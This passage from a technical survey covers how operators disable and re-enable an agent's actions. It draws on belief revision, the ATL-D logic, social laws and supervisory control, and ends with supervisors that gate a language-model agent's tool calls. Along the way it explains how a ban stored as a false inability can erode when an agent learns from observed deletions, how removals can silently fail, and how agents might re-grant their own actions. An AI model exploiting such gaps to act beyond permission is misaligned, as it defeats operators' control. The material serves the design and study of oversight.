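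But suppose the theory had no law about losing the token, so that buying could end with or without it. Each state with a token would then have two *buy* arrows. One arrow per state is enough to make buying possible, so minimal change puts back only one, and none of the resulting models allows both outcomes as the original did. The operator would have disabled and re-enabled the same action type without restoring the original model.

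### Learning from failed attempts

Varzinczak's operators take a law as input, so someone has to work out which law is wrong. Klassen and colleagues instead let the agent decide from its observations how to change its beliefs about actions. They use the situation calculus, a logic in which a situation is a history of actions. In this logic, $\mathit{Poss}(a, s)$ means that action $a$ is possible in situation $s$, and a precondition axiom gives the conditions for this.

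The agent considers many situations possible and ranks them by plausibility. The designer marks unlikely circumstances with predicates called abnormalities and gives each one a weight. A situation is less plausible when its abnormalities have a higher total weight. The agent believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible situations that its observations have not ruled out.

In the main example, an agent tries to pick up a cup and then senses that its hand is empty. The designer has provided three possible explanations, each with a weight, and the agent picks the combination with the lowest total. A one-time failure has weight 2, an object that can never be picked up has weight 3, and a general rule that slippery things can't be picked up has weight 4. After one failure, the agent believes it was a one-time failure. After a second, two one-time failures would weigh 4, so it decides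 that the cup can never be picked up. Then it fails to pick up a dish. A permanent problem with the cup plus a one-time failure with the dish would weigh 5, so the agent concludes that slippery things can't be picked up and that the cup and dish are slippery. The agent actually can't pick up anything, so this conclusion is still too narrow.

The same method works for preconditions. Klassen (2021), in *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, gives the axiom

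$$\mathit{Poss}(\mathit{pick}(x), s) \equiv \neg \mathit{Ab}_1(s) \vee \forall y\, \neg \mathit{Holding}(y, s).$$

Here $\mathit{Ab}_1$ is an abnormality, so the agent initially assumes that $\mathit{Ab}_1$ is false and believes that it can always pick things up. When it senses that $\mathit{Ab}_1$ is true, it comes to believe that it can pick something up only if its hands are empty. Without the negation sign before $\mathit{Ab}_1$, the agent starts out believing that its hands must be empty, and the same observation convinces it that it can always pick things up.

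An operator can't directly disable an action in this framework, because the agent changes its beliefs about how actions work only through observation. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the agent can't learn such facts by being told them, as a person might from a physics textbook. The operator would have to build the restriction into the original axioms or arrange for the agent to observe evidence for it.

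### A ban stored as an inability

Both accounts aim to make an agent's beliefs about its abilities more accurate. This works against an operator who has disabled deletion by giving the mail agent a false belief about what it can do.

The agent won't plan a deletion, so it will rarely test the belief on purpose, but a prewritten routine might still call the delete command. In Klassen and colleagues' model, once an action has happened, the agent rules out every situation in which that action was impossible. So when the command succeeds, the agent must accept that it could delete a message on that occasion. How far the agent generalises from this depends on the designer's weights. Suppose that "deletion worked just this once" has weight 2 and "deletion works in general" has weight 3, as for the cup. The ban then holds after one success but not after a second. Raising the second weight only postpones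 this, because each further success adds 2 to the total weight of explaining them all as exceptions.

Seeing another program delete a message is weaker evidence that the mail agent can delete one itself. The framework has only one agent, although Klassen and colleagues suggest an extension in which something else can act without the agent's knowledge. Even with that extension, the mail agent would have to assume that what works for the other program also works for it. That assumption is reasonable if both use the same account, but less so if the other program has administrator rights.

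In either case, the agent can delete again without having been given permission. It has not disobeyed anyone, because it has no belief about a prohibition and has only corrected a mistake. In Varzinczak's account, the risk depends on who runs the algorithms. He presents them as tools for an engineer, who could choose not to correct this particular mistake, but an agent revising its own theory would have no reason to leave it uncorrected.

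The objection doesn't apply if the server actually refuses the agent's delete commands. The belief is then true, and every attempt confirms it. But the refusal is what prevents deletion, and the belief only saves the agent from making plans that would fail.

### Storing permission separately

One reply is to let the agent keep believing that it can delete messages, and to record separately whether it is allowed to. The planner then uses an action only if the agent believes it is both possible and permitted. Seeing a message deleted confirms the agent's belief that it can delete messages, but doesn't change the permission record.

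The details of this record matter. Suppose an engineer adds an atom $\mathit{permitted}$ to the coffee agent's theory and bans buying with the static law $\neg\mathit{permitted}$. Varzinczak's operators never change static laws when they change action laws, so the ban is safe from anything the agent learns about buying. The trouble comes when the operator lifts the ban by contracting that law. States in which buying is permitted are now possible, but they are new to the agent, and the algorithm assumes that buying is impossible in any new state. The result includes

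$$\mathit{permitted} \to [\mathit{buy}]\bot,$$

so the agent believes that it can't buy whenever it may. Treating permission as a fact that can vary from state to state, like having a token, avoids this. The theory then covers both cases from the start, and lifting the ban changes only the agent's belief about its current state.

Storing permission separately also requires a rule that the record of permission changes only on the operator's instruction, whatever the agent observes. Without this rule, a program that sees others delete messages all day could treat that as some evidence that deletion is allowed and conclude that it is, which raises the objection again in a new form. Neither theory provides such a rule, so the designer has to add it, along with a planner that respects the record. If the planner gives permission too little weight, the agent can use its accurate understanding of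 deletion to delete messages without permission.

### Protecting the false belief

The operator could instead keep the ban as an inability and stop observations from changing it. Eiter, Erdem and colleagues (2005) divide an action theory into laws that may change and laws that may not, so the operator could put "deletion is impossible" among the fixed laws. But when new evidence conflicts with a fixed law, the agent has to revise something else. Varzinczak notes that if a fixed requirement keeps an action executable, Eiter and colleagues' method may have to withdraw a static law to accommodate a new effect. If the fixed law is false, the agent may have to give up true beliefs to keep it.

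In the situation calculus, the operator could make the ban something the agent knows. In Klassen and colleagues' terms, this means that the ban holds in every situation the agent considers possible, however implausible. If the agent then deletes a message, none of these situations fits what has happened. Its beliefs become inconsistent, so it believes every sentence, including both that it may delete messages and that it may not. Its beliefs stay inconsistent because observations can rule situations out but can't bring them back.

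The designer can prevent this by giving the agent another explanation for the evidence. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent tries to pick up a cup and then senses that its hand is empty. If a failed grip has a higher weight than a false sensor reading, the agent concludes that it is holding the cup and the sensor is wrong. A mail agent with a protected ban could decide that its logs are wrong whenever they show another program using its account to delete a message, which would make it less able to notice real data loss. Alternatively, the designer could allow only one-time exceptions, so that no number of successes overturns the ban. The agent's beliefs would stay consistent, but it would treat every deletion as a fluke and never expect the next one.

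As with Makinson's screened revision, the operator can't lift a protected ban by ordinary means. An agent that knows deletion is impossible no longer considers any situation in which deletion works, so the operator would have to replace the agent's theory from outside.

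## A logic for granting and revoking actions

Varzinczak's and Klassen's theories deal with an agent's beliefs about its actions, whereas in a logic that Galimullin and colleagues presented in July 2026, the operator changes which actions the agent has. This logic, ATL with Dynamic Actions (ATL-D), extends alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic for verifying what groups of agents can bring about. Researchers have applied ATL to electronic voting and autonomous submarines.

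An ATL formula describes a fixed system. An ATL-D formula can also state what the agents could do if someone granted them an action or took one away. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Gladyshev et al., 2025) presents an earlier extension of ATL for verifying and designing changes to a system, but those changes can't alter the agents' sets of actions.

### Available actions and their outcomes

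ATL-D represents a system as a concurrent game structure $\mathcal{G} = (V, \ell, d, o)$, where $V$ is the set of states and $\ell$ gives the facts that are true in each state. The availability function $d$ gives the nonempty set $d(a, v)$ of actions that agent $a$ can choose in state $v$. All agents choose at the same time, and the transition function $o$ gives the state that each combination of choices leads to.

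In most versions of ATL, $o$ is defined only for combinations of actions that the agents can choose. Galimullin and colleagues define it for every combination, including those in which an agent uses an action it doesn't have. The model therefore already contains the outcome of a disabled action, and granting or revoking an action changes only $d$.

ATL formulas describe what a group of agents $A$ can guarantee, whatever the other agents do:

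| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle \mathbf{X}\varphi$ | $A$ can make $\varphi$ true in the next state. |
| $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle \mathbf{F}\varphi$ | $A$ can make $\varphi$ true eventually. |
| $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle \mathbf{G}\varphi$ | $A$ can keep $\varphi$ true forever. |
| $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle \psi\,\mathbf{R}\,\varphi$ | $A$ can keep $\varphi$ true up to and including the moment when $\psi$ becomes true, or forever if it never does. |

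If $A$ is the empty group, written $\emptyset$, the formula means that the outcome is certain whatever any agent does.

ATL-D adds a formula $\mathit{has}(a, \alpha)$, which is true in the states where agent $a$ has action $\alpha$, and two kinds of update. The formula $[\varphi : \alpha \to A]^+ \psi$ means that $\psi$ is true after the agents in $A$ receive $\alpha$ in every state where the condition $\varphi$ holds. With a minus sign, the agents lose $\alpha$ in those states. One update can contain several such instructions, which take effect together. Let $U(a, v)$ be the set of actions that the update names for agent $a$ in state $v$. A grant replaces $d(a, v)$ with

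$$d(a, v) \cup U(a, v),$$

and a removal replaces it with

$$d(a, v) \setminus U(a, v),$$

unless that set is empty, in which case $d(a, v)$ stays as it was.

### Moving the oxygen tank

The main example in the paper has two robots carrying an oxygen tank to Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. The tank starts in the salon, and the other two places are Bob's room and a balcony, which is warm. The three places form a circle. Robot $r_1$ can go left or right, but $r_2$ can only go left. The tank is heavy, so it moves only if both robots go the same way:

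| Tank is in | Both go left | Both go right | They go different ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salon | Balcony | Bob's room | Salon |
| Balcony | Bob's room | Salon | Balcony |
| Bob's room | Salon | Balcony | Bob's room |

The robots can deliver the oxygen tank by going left twice, but this takes the tank across the balcony, and it should stay out of the heat. They can't go right together because $r_2$ lacks that action. The operator grants $r_2$ the action in every state with the update $[\top : \mathit{right} \to \{r_2\}]^+$, where the condition $\top$ is always true. The robots can now reach Bob's room in one step.

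They can also still take the tank over the balcony. To prevent this, the operator removes *left* from $r_1$ everywhere except in Bob's room. After both updates, the tank can't reach the balcony before it has been to Bob:

$$[\top : \mathit{right} \to \{r_2\}]^+ \, [\neg\mathit{atBob} : \mathit{left} \to \{r_1\}]^- \, \langle\!\langle \emptyset \rangle\!\rangle\, \mathit{atBob}\,\mathbf{R}\,\neg\mathit{warm}.$$

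This formula is true in the salon, but it doesn't guarantee a delivery. The robots satisfy it even if $r_2$ keeps going left, which stops the tank from moving. If the operator had made only the removal, the tank would have been stuck in the salon, because outside Bob's room $r_1$ could only go right and $r_2$ could only go left. The formula would still have been true. An operator therefore needs to check separately that the robots can still do their job, for example with $\langle\!\langle \{r_1, r_2\} \rangle\!\rangle \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{atBob}$.

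An operator can use the same two checks to look for substitute actions before disabling anything. In a model of the mail agent, the operator could remove *delete* and check whether $\langle\!\langle \emptyset \rangle\!\rangle \mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{lost}$ holds, meaning that no message is ever lost. The formula is false because the agent can still move messages to the trash, which the server empties after 30 days. If the operator also removes that action, the formula becomes true, and the agent can still get under its quota by archiving. ATL-D doesn't represent action costs, so the operator can't use it to predict that the planner would choose the trash, but that prediction isn't needed because the formula covers every choice the agent could make. The result does depend on the model being accurate. If the designer had left out the server's emptying of the trash, the formula would wrongly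 hold with only *delete* removed.

ATL-D's formulas state whether the agents have a suitable strategy after an update, where a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. They don't describe what an agent does if it is halfway through a strategy when one of its actions is revoked.

### Removals that don't take effect

If a removal would leave an agent with no action in some state, it has no effect on that agent in that state. This preserves the assumption, standard in this field, that every agent has at least one action in every state, which Galimullin and colleagues call reasonableness. The system moves to its next state only when every agent has chosen an action, so it would stop if one agent had none.

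Under this rule, an operator's attempt to disable too much can fail. Suppose the operator of the two robots wants to keep the tank off the balcony and tries to remove *left* from $r_2$ before granting it any other action. Since *left* is $r_2$'s only action, $r_2$ keeps it, and the robots can still carry the tank onto the balcony.

With the mail agent, a broad ban could have less effect than a narrow one. Suppose its only actions are deleting, archiving and moving to the trash. An operator can remove deletion alone, but if the operator tries to remove all three in one update, the update fails and the agent keeps them all. Three separate updates would work better, because only the last would fail. The agent would then keep whichever action the operator tried to remove last, so the operator should remove the most dangerous one first.

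A removal can fail without any warning in the logic, but the operator can detect this by checking $\neg\mathit{has}(a, \alpha)$ after the update. A model checker (a program that tests formulas against a model) can list every state where the formula is false.

Another precaution is to give each agent an action such as *wait* and never remove it. Removing any other action then always takes effect. However, *wait* has to be safe in every state, and it isn't safe for robots holding an oxygen tank on a warm balcony.

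Galimullin and colleagues mention, but leave for future work, an alternative rule under which the agent would lose some of its actions when it can't lose all of them. The designer would then have to rank each agent's actions to decide which ones to revoke.

Reasonableness is a convention of the logic, and real software need not follow it. A check outside the agent can refuse all three of the mail agent's commands, leaving the agent unable to achieve anything. The ATL-D model would still show the agent deleting and archiving messages, so it would overstate both the danger and the agent's usefulness.

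### Does granting undo removing?

Galimullin and colleagues don't examine whether removing an action and then granting it again restores the original model. The derivation below is not in their paper, but it uses only their definitions.

Suppose the operator removes actions with one update and later grants them with the same instructions. Assume that the conditions are about plain facts, such as whether the tank is in Bob's room. Updates never change which facts are true in a state, so both updates name the same set $U$ for each agent and state. The result is

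$$(d \setminus U) \cup U = d \cup U.$$

If the removal didn't take effect, the grant still produces $d \cup U$. Restoration therefore holds exactly when $U$ is contained in $d$, meaning each agent already had every action the update names, in every state where the update names it.

An operator who writes one instruction for several agents can easily break this condition. Suppose the operator of the original system removes *right* from both robots because the floor is wet. Robot $r_1$ loses it, but $r_2$ never had it. When the floor dries, the operator grants *right* to both. In the model, $r_2$ now has an action it lacked before, and the robots can carry the tank from Bob's room straight to the balcony, which used to take two moves. But the paper says $r_2$ can only go left because it can't turn, and an update to $d$ won't enable it to turn.

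AGM contraction behaves in the same way when an operator contracts by a belief the agent doesn't hold and then adds it. But ATL-D avoids the office agent's problem, where restoring messages also restored payments, because $d$ lists actions separately and an update changes only the actions it names. If payments depend on messages, however, the model won't reflect this when someone removes messages, unless the designer has built the dependence into the outcomes or the operator also removes payments.

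ATL-D also avoids the problem with Varzinczak's revisions, which could bring back only one of an action's two possible outcomes. In ATL-D, $o$ specifies the outcomes, and no update changes it.

#### Conditions that change with the update

To avoid granting an agent an action it never had, the operator might restrict the update to states where the agent has the action, written $\mathit{has}(a, \alpha)$. This guarantees that $U$ is contained in $d$. The removal works as intended, but when the operator repeats the condition in the grant, the logic evaluates it in the changed model. The agent now has the action only in states where it was the agent's only action and the removal failed. So the grant adds nothing, and the action stays disabled.

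Conditions about what agents can achieve may produce a mix of the two outcomes. Suppose the operator of the original robots removes *left* from $r_1$ wherever the robots could have the tank on the balcony in the next step, that is, where $\langle\!\langle \{r_1, r_2\} \rangle\!\rangle \mathbf{X}\,\mathit{warm}$ holds. This is true in the salon and on the balcony, where the tank can stay. After the removal, the robots can no longer move the tank from the salon to the balcony, so the condition becomes false in the salon but stays true on the balcony. If the operator then grants *left* under the same condition, $r_1$ gets it back only on the balcony, and a tank in the salon can never leave.

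A more reliable method is to record, before the removal, where each agent has the action. The labels in $\ell$ can hold this record as a plain fact, which the operator can use as the condition for both updates. Then $U$ is contained in $d$ and doesn't change, so restoration is exact.

Even this works only if nobody else has removed the action in the meantime. Suppose one administrator disables deletion because of a bug, and another disables it because of a court order to preserve evidence. When the first administrator fixes the bug and grants deletion again, that also lifts the second ban. Like an AGM belief set, $d$ contains no reasons, so it can't show that one reason for the ban still applies.

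#### Disabled actions that ATL can't detect

Because disabled actions keep their outcomes, two systems can behave identically now and differ once someone grants an action. Galimullin and colleagues use such a pair to prove that ATL-D can express things that ATL can't. Each system has one agent with two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first has a single state, where $p$ is true, and both actions leave the agent there. The second also has a state where $p$ is false, which the agent could reach with $\beta$ if $\beta$ weren't disabled.

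No ATL formula distinguishes the two starting states, because in both systems the agent can only keep $p$ true. But granting $\beta$ lets the agent in the second system make $p$ false. If $p$ means that all messages are safe, the first agent has no way to delete mail, while the second has one that is switched off. An operator who verifies only what agents can do now would get the same result for both systems.

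The paper also proves that a logic with only removals can't express everything that grants can, or vice versa. Reasoning about re-enabling actions therefore requires more than a logic of prohibitions.

### Social laws

Long before ATL-D, researchers studied removals under the name "social laws", which are rules that restrict what agents in a shared system may do. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz wrote the seminal paper on them in 1995. Systems governed by such laws are called normative systems. ATL-D can represent two existing kinds of social law as removals.

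In a 2007 account by van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, a law lists the states in which each agent may not perform each action. The law is effective if its goal always holds once the forbidden transitions are removed. ATL-D uses conditions rather than lists, so it can't distinguish two states that satisfy all the same formulas. Galimullin and colleagues solve this by giving each state of a finite model its own label. They prove that a law is effective exactly when the corresponding removal in ATL-D guarantees the goal.

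The other kind comes from *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024). These laws state when an action is allowed, and the condition can be any formula of the paper's ATL-based language. To translate such a law into ATL-D, the operator removes the action wherever the condition is false.

The translation preserves a law's effect, but not the way an operator would lift the law. In Galimullin and Kuijer's system, a formula can specify the law under which it is evaluated, while the model still includes every action available to each agent without the law. To re-enable an action, the operator stops applying the law, which makes the original set of actions available again. The operator never has to grant anything, so none of the problems with conditions arise.

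Keeping the laws separate also helps the two administrators who each disabled deletion. Galimullin and Kuijer define a product of two laws, which allows an action only if both laws allow it. If each administrator has a law, the first can withdraw theirs and leave the court order in force.

But the product has its own version of the reasonableness rule, under which an agent may do anything in a state where the two laws together forbid all its actions. Suppose the mail agent can only delete messages, move them to the trash or archive them. If one law forbids the first two actions and another forbids archiving, their product allows all three. Galimullin and Kuijer also define a composition, which applies one law and then applies the other to the resulting system. If the ban on deletion and the trash comes first, the second law would forbid the only action left, so it has no effect and the agent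 can only archive. An operator can therefore keep the more important law in force by applying it first.

Both approaches assume that agents obey. According to *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), researchers have assumed since Shoham and Tennenholtz that all agents obey the chosen laws unconditionally, and relaxing this assumption is an urgent problem. One difficulty is explaining why a self-interested agent would obey a law that lowers its returns. This question can't arise in ATL-D, because an agent cannot choose a revoked action. A proof that the tank stays off the balcony therefore applies to real robots only if something stops $r_1$ from going left.

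### What agents learn from an update

ATL-D assumes the agents know which state they are in. Its extension ATEL-D drops this assumption by adding, for each agent, a relation between the states the agent can't tell apart. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every state it can't tell apart from the actual one. It must choose the same action in states it can't tell apart, and it must have the same actions available in all of them, so it always knows which actions it has.

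This affects what happens when an operator grants or removes an action under a condition. If a robot loses *left* only on the balcony, it can work out from its own options whether it is on the balcony. ATEL-D therefore informs every agent whose actions an update targets whether the condition holds. An update has the form $[\varphi : \alpha \to A, B]^{\pm}$, where $A$ contains the agents that gain or lose the action and $B$ contains any others that the operator wants to inform. If $\sim_a$ relates the states that agent $a$ can't distinguish, and $\sim_\varphi$ relates states that agree on $\varphi$, then for each informed agent the new relation is

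$$\sim'_a \;=\; \sim_a \cap \sim_\varphi.$$

The update is public when $B$ contains every agent. If $A$ is empty, the update changes nobody's actions and is just an announcement.

In the second version of the oxygen-tank example, the robots have poor sensors. Robot $r_2$ has a thermometer, so it can recognise the balcony but can't distinguish the salon from Bob's room. Robot $r_1$ measures the Wi-Fi signal, which is strong only in Bob's room, so it can't distinguish the salon from the balcony. The tank is in the salon, and the operator wants the robots to reach Bob in one step.

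Granting *right* to $r_2$ everywhere is no longer enough, because an unconditional update gives the robots no information about where they are. If the operator grants it only outside Bob's room, $r_2$ learns it isn't in Bob's room. Its thermometer rules out the balcony, so it knows it is in the salon. But $r_1$, which already has both actions, still doesn't know whether to go right from the salon or left from the balcony. The operator has to grant *right* only in places that are neither warm nor Bob's room, which leaves just the salon, and tell $r_1$ the condition.

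This information also affects restoration, which again follows from the definitions. An update can remove pairs of states from $\sim_a$ but can't put them back. Suppose the operator removes *left* from $r_1$ on the balcony and later grants it again there. The robot has all its original actions, but it can now tell the balcony from the salon, which it couldn't before. Full restoration therefore requires that the informed agents already knew whether the condition held, or that the update was unconditional.

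For some operators this would be a serious drawback. If a company disables an agent's payments only during audits, the agent knows whenever an audit is under way. In ATEL-D an agent learns this even if the removal fails, so an operator who tried to remove all the agent's actions during an audit would reveal the audit without restricting the agent.

Galimullin and colleagues also describe a definition in which the agent works out the condition from the actions it receives instead of being told it. They prefer the explicit version because it can represent more kinds of communication, including public announcements.

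### The difficulty of checking and finding updates

Checking an ATL-D formula against a finite model is P-complete, as it is for ATL, so the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model and the formula. When the algorithm reaches an update, it finds the states where the conditions hold, changes the available actions there, and evaluates the rest of the formula in the new model. The number of updated models it considers is at most the length of the formula.

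The main obstacle for an operator is likely to be the size of the model. The number of states can double with each new fact, like the number of candidate theories in Varzinczak's algorithm. The transition function also needs an entry for every combination of actions in every state, so ten agents with ten actions each require ten billion entries per state.

When agents have limited knowledge, model checking becomes $\Delta_2^p$-complete. Problems in $\Delta_2^p$ can be solved in polynomial time with an oracle for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Model checking is harder here because it requires finding strategies that treat indistinguishable states alike. Updates don't increase this complexity, since the same result already holds for ATL with knowledge.

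An operator may also want to know which actions to grant or remove. Galimullin and colleagues study this as the bounded update existence problem, which is to decide, for a given model, state, goal formula and number $n$, whether some sequence of updates of total size at most $n$ makes the goal true. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, whether the operator may use grants, removals or both. Checking a proposed sequence is easy, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case.

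The proof shows that an algorithm for finding grants could also solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses, such as "$p_1$ or $p_2$ or $p_3$" and "not $p_1$ or not $p_3$ or $p_4$", and the task is to choose truth values that satisfy them all. Galimullin and colleagues turn each instance into a system with one agent, where choosing which actions to grant amounts to choosing truth values. From the state for a clause, the agent can pick one of its three parts and move to the state for the variable in that part. That state has two actions, one leading to "true" and the other to "false", both initially disabled. The goal formula requires that in every clause the agent can pick a part whose variable leads to the value that makes the part true, and not to the opposite value. In the example, enabling the action leading to "true" for $p_2$ and $p_4$ is enough.

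Related problems are equally hard. Galimullin and Kuijer show that finding a social law that achieves a given goal is NP-complete, as Shoham and Tennenholtz had shown for laws with simpler conditions. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that creating or revising norms from records of agents' behaviour is also NP-complete, and proposes approximate norms and faster heuristic methods as next steps. These are worst-case results, so an operator with a small system and a short list of candidate updates could still try every update.

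The limit $n$ represents how much change the operator will accept. Galimullin and colleagues justify it by noting that dramatic changes can be undesirable or too expensive. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge argue in *Conservative Social Laws* that people are also more likely to accept a social law that departs as little as possible from existing practice. But a shorter update can disable more actions than a longer one. In ATL-D, for example, removing *left* everywhere takes fewer symbols than removing it only in the salon.

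### What ATL-D leaves for later

ATL-D describes making actions available and unavailable, but it isn't a theory of revisable beliefs. In ATEL-D an agent knows which actions it has and can't be wrong about them, so it has nothing to revise. Galimullin and colleagues suggest replacing knowledge with belief and applying belief revision, including AGM, but leave this to future work. *Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) already combines rationality postulates for revision with a logic based on ATL, but applies them to the intentions that groups of agents share, not to the actions available to them.

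The operator's control over an ATL-D system also depends on agents being unable to re-enable their own actions. Updates come from outside the system, and no agent's strategy can include one. *The Next Level of Long-Term Agent Autonomy* (Grosinger, 2025) calls for agents that acquire knowledge and abilities proactively. Galimullin and colleagues suggest developing ATL-D in this direction, so that agents could decide for themselves which actions to gain or drop, and could grant or prohibit one another's actions. An operator who disabled an action in such a system would also have to control who could grant it again.

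Wholly new actions are another open problem. The designer of an ATL-D model has to list every possible action in advance, along with its outcome in every state. If someone installs a new tool on the mail agent's server, the model has no entry for it. Until the designer extends the model, the operator can't use an update to remove the tool or check what the agent could do with it.

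## When disabling actions is enough to guarantee safe behaviour

An ATL-D update changes the availability function $d$ once, so an operator who later wants a different set of actions must update it again. In supervisory control, a program called a supervisor makes these changes itself, after every event. Ramadge and Wonham started this theory to control systems such as factories and communication networks, and they survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). Some events can't be disabled, and the theory gives an exact test of whether disabling the others is enough to guarantee safe behaviour.

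### Controllable and uncontrollable events

A discrete-event system changes state when an event occurs, such as a customer joining a queue. Ramadge and Wonham ignore the timing of events and consider only their order. They model the system as an automaton $G$, which has an initial state and arrows between states, each labelled with an event. A run is a string of events that follows the arrows from the initial state, and $L(G)$ is the set of all runs.

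The set of events $\Sigma$ consists of controllable events $\Sigma_c$, which a supervisor can disable at any time, and uncontrollable events $\Sigma_u$, which it can't disable, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. The supervisor can't force any event to occur. Formally, it is a function that maps each run so far to the set of events that may come next, and this set must include every uncontrollable event.

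Since the set depends on the run so far, the supervisor needs no separate operation to re-enable an action. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms and must never be in the same room. The supervisor can close every door but one. When one animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in. Once both are back where they started, either may leave again. Closing a door doesn't change $G$, so reopening it restores exactly the moves that were possible before.

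Let $K$ be the set of runs that the operator wants to allow, and let $\overline{K}$ contain these runs and all their beginnings. $K$ is controllable if

$$\overline{K}\Sigma_u \cap L(G) \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

The left side contains every run that can occur when one uncontrollable event follows an acceptable run so far. The condition requires all of these runs to be acceptable too. Ramadge and Wonham show that if $K$ is nonempty and contains every beginning of each of its runs, some supervisor can restrict the system to exactly $K$ if and only if $K$ is controllable. Controllability in this sense is a property of a requirement and a system, unlike runtime controllability, which is the degree to which a running agent yields to instructions.

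### The mail agent as an automaton

This example models a single message in a mailbox that is over quota. The agent can delete the message, move it to the trash or archive it, and the supervisor can disable any of these actions. Two events are uncontrollable: the server can purge the trash, and the server's administrator can permanently switch the purge off. The model stops once the message is lost or archived.

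| State | Controllable events | Uncontrollable events |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, purge on (initial) | *delete* → Lost; *trash* → Trash, purge on; *archive* → Archive | *off* → Mailbox, purge off |
| Trash, purge on | none | *purge* → Lost; *off* → Trash, purge off |
| Mailbox, purge off | *delete* → Lost; *trash* → Trash, purge off; *archive* → Archive | none |
| Trash, purge off | none | none |
| Archive | none | none |
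| Lost | none | none |

This automaton has ten runs, including the empty one. The operator requires that the message is never lost, which rules out three of them: *delete*, *off* followed by *delete*, and *trash* followed by *purge*. The other seven form $K$, but $K$ isn't controllable, because the run *trash* is acceptable and no supervisor can prevent *purge* from following it.

The supervisor therefore has to disable the move to the trash before the agent makes it. This also rules out a harmless run, *trash* followed by *off*, because the supervisor can't guarantee that the administrator will switch the purge off in time. Five runs remain: the empty run, *archive*, *off*, *off* followed by *trash*, and *off* followed by *archive*. These runs satisfy the condition, so the supervisor never enables deletion, disables the move to the trash at the start, and enables that move once the purge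 is off.

If the administrator can switch the purge on again, a message in the trash is never safe, because two uncontrollable events, switching the purge on and the purge itself, are enough to lose it. The supervisor therefore has to keep the trash disabled even while the purge is off. But if switching the purge on requires the supervisor's permission, that event becomes controllable, and the supervisor can let the agent use the trash and refuse permission while a message is there.

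The model is stricter than the real server, which empties the trash only after 30 days. An agent that checked the trash daily could rescue messages in time, but an ordinary supervisor can't make it do so. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to supervisors that can force events. Such a supervisor could leave the trash enabled if it could always force a rescue before the purge.

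### The largest safe behaviour

When $K$ isn't controllable, the operator can look for its largest controllable subset. Every $K$ has exactly one, because any union of controllable sets of runs is also controllable. This subset is called the largest controllable sublanguage of $K$ and written $K^{\uparrow}$. For the mail agent, $K^{\uparrow}$ consists of the five runs above. A supervisor that enforces $K^{\uparrow}$ disables actions only when the requirement makes it necessary. If $K^{\uparrow}$ is empty, disabling actions can't guarantee the requirement.

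*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) reviews an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm repeatedly removes states where an uncontrollable event can break the requirement, states that no run can reach, and states from which no run can finish its task. For the mail agent, it removes "Trash, purge on". If the administrator can restart the purge, an uncontrollable event now leads from "Trash, purge off" to a removed state, so the next round removes "Trash, purge off" too.

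A supervisor could keep every message safe by disabling everything, so the algorithm checks whether tasks can finish. Ramadge and Wonham let the designer mark the states that represent completed tasks. In the mail example, these are all the states where the message is outside the mailbox and no longer counts toward the quota. A system is nonblocking if it can still reach a marked state from any point in a run. The mail agent's supervisor is nonblocking because the agent can always archive the message.

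Suppose the archive is full. The task can now finish safely only if the administrator switches the purge off and the agent then uses the trash. The administrator may never do this, but the system is still nonblocking because the definition requires only that a way to finish exists. If the administrator can't switch the purge off either, no supervisor is both safe and nonblocking.

Supervisors can also work together, with an event enabled only if all of them enable it. One administrator can then lift a ban without lifting another's, as in Galimullin and Kuijer's product of social laws. Unlike in that product, the bans still apply in states where together they forbid every action. If one supervisor disables archiving and another disables deletion and the trash, the agent can do nothing, even though each supervisor alone would let it finish.

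Computing $K^{\uparrow}$ takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system. For 40 messages, each in one of four places, and one purge switch, the automaton has $2 \times 4^{40}$ states, or about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. The operator can avoid building it by running a small supervisor for each message. Ramadge and Wonham do something similar for a factory with three machines and a buffer, where a few small supervisors together exert exactly the same control as a single one with 96 states and 302 transitions.

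### A supervisor for tool calls

To apply the theory to a language-model agent, a designer has to decide what counts as an event. Tool calls are a natural choice because, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out, the agent's reasoning has external effects only through them. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) treats the agent's tool calls as controllable, and tool results, human decisions and incidents as uncontrollable. A program outside the model executes a proposed call only if it matches a known action, its arguments pass a validator, its preconditions hold, and the supervisor permits it.

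Gu and Zhu model the system as a Petri net, in which an action can occur only if the marks it needs are present. A human approval adds a mark, and a deployment uses it up. Each approval therefore re-enables deployment once, and deploying disables it again. If the program stored an "approved" flag instead, an attacker could reuse an old approval.

The main example is an agent that writes a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, gets approval from a human, and deploys the patch. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze. Once a rollout has started, the deployment infrastructure completes it automatically. If an incident occurs before the rollout finishes, the release can still go live during the freeze, which breaks the requirement. The only safe supervisors therefore disable the start of every rollout, so the agent can never deploy.

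Gu and Zhu solve this by splitting the rollout into two steps. The infrastructure stages the release, and then the agent publishes it. The supervisor can block publishing during a freeze and allow it afterwards. With this change, 30 of the 32 reachable states are safe and the agent can deploy.

Being able to end a freeze can let an agent do more even before the freeze begins. Gu and Zhu tested a version in which the supervisor could stop a rollout from completing, but a freeze, once started, was permanent. An approval given before a freeze could then never be used. To keep the system nonblocking, the supervisor disabled approval, so the agent never deployed, even if no incident happened. Adding a way to abandon a rollout didn't help, but adding an event that ends the freeze did.

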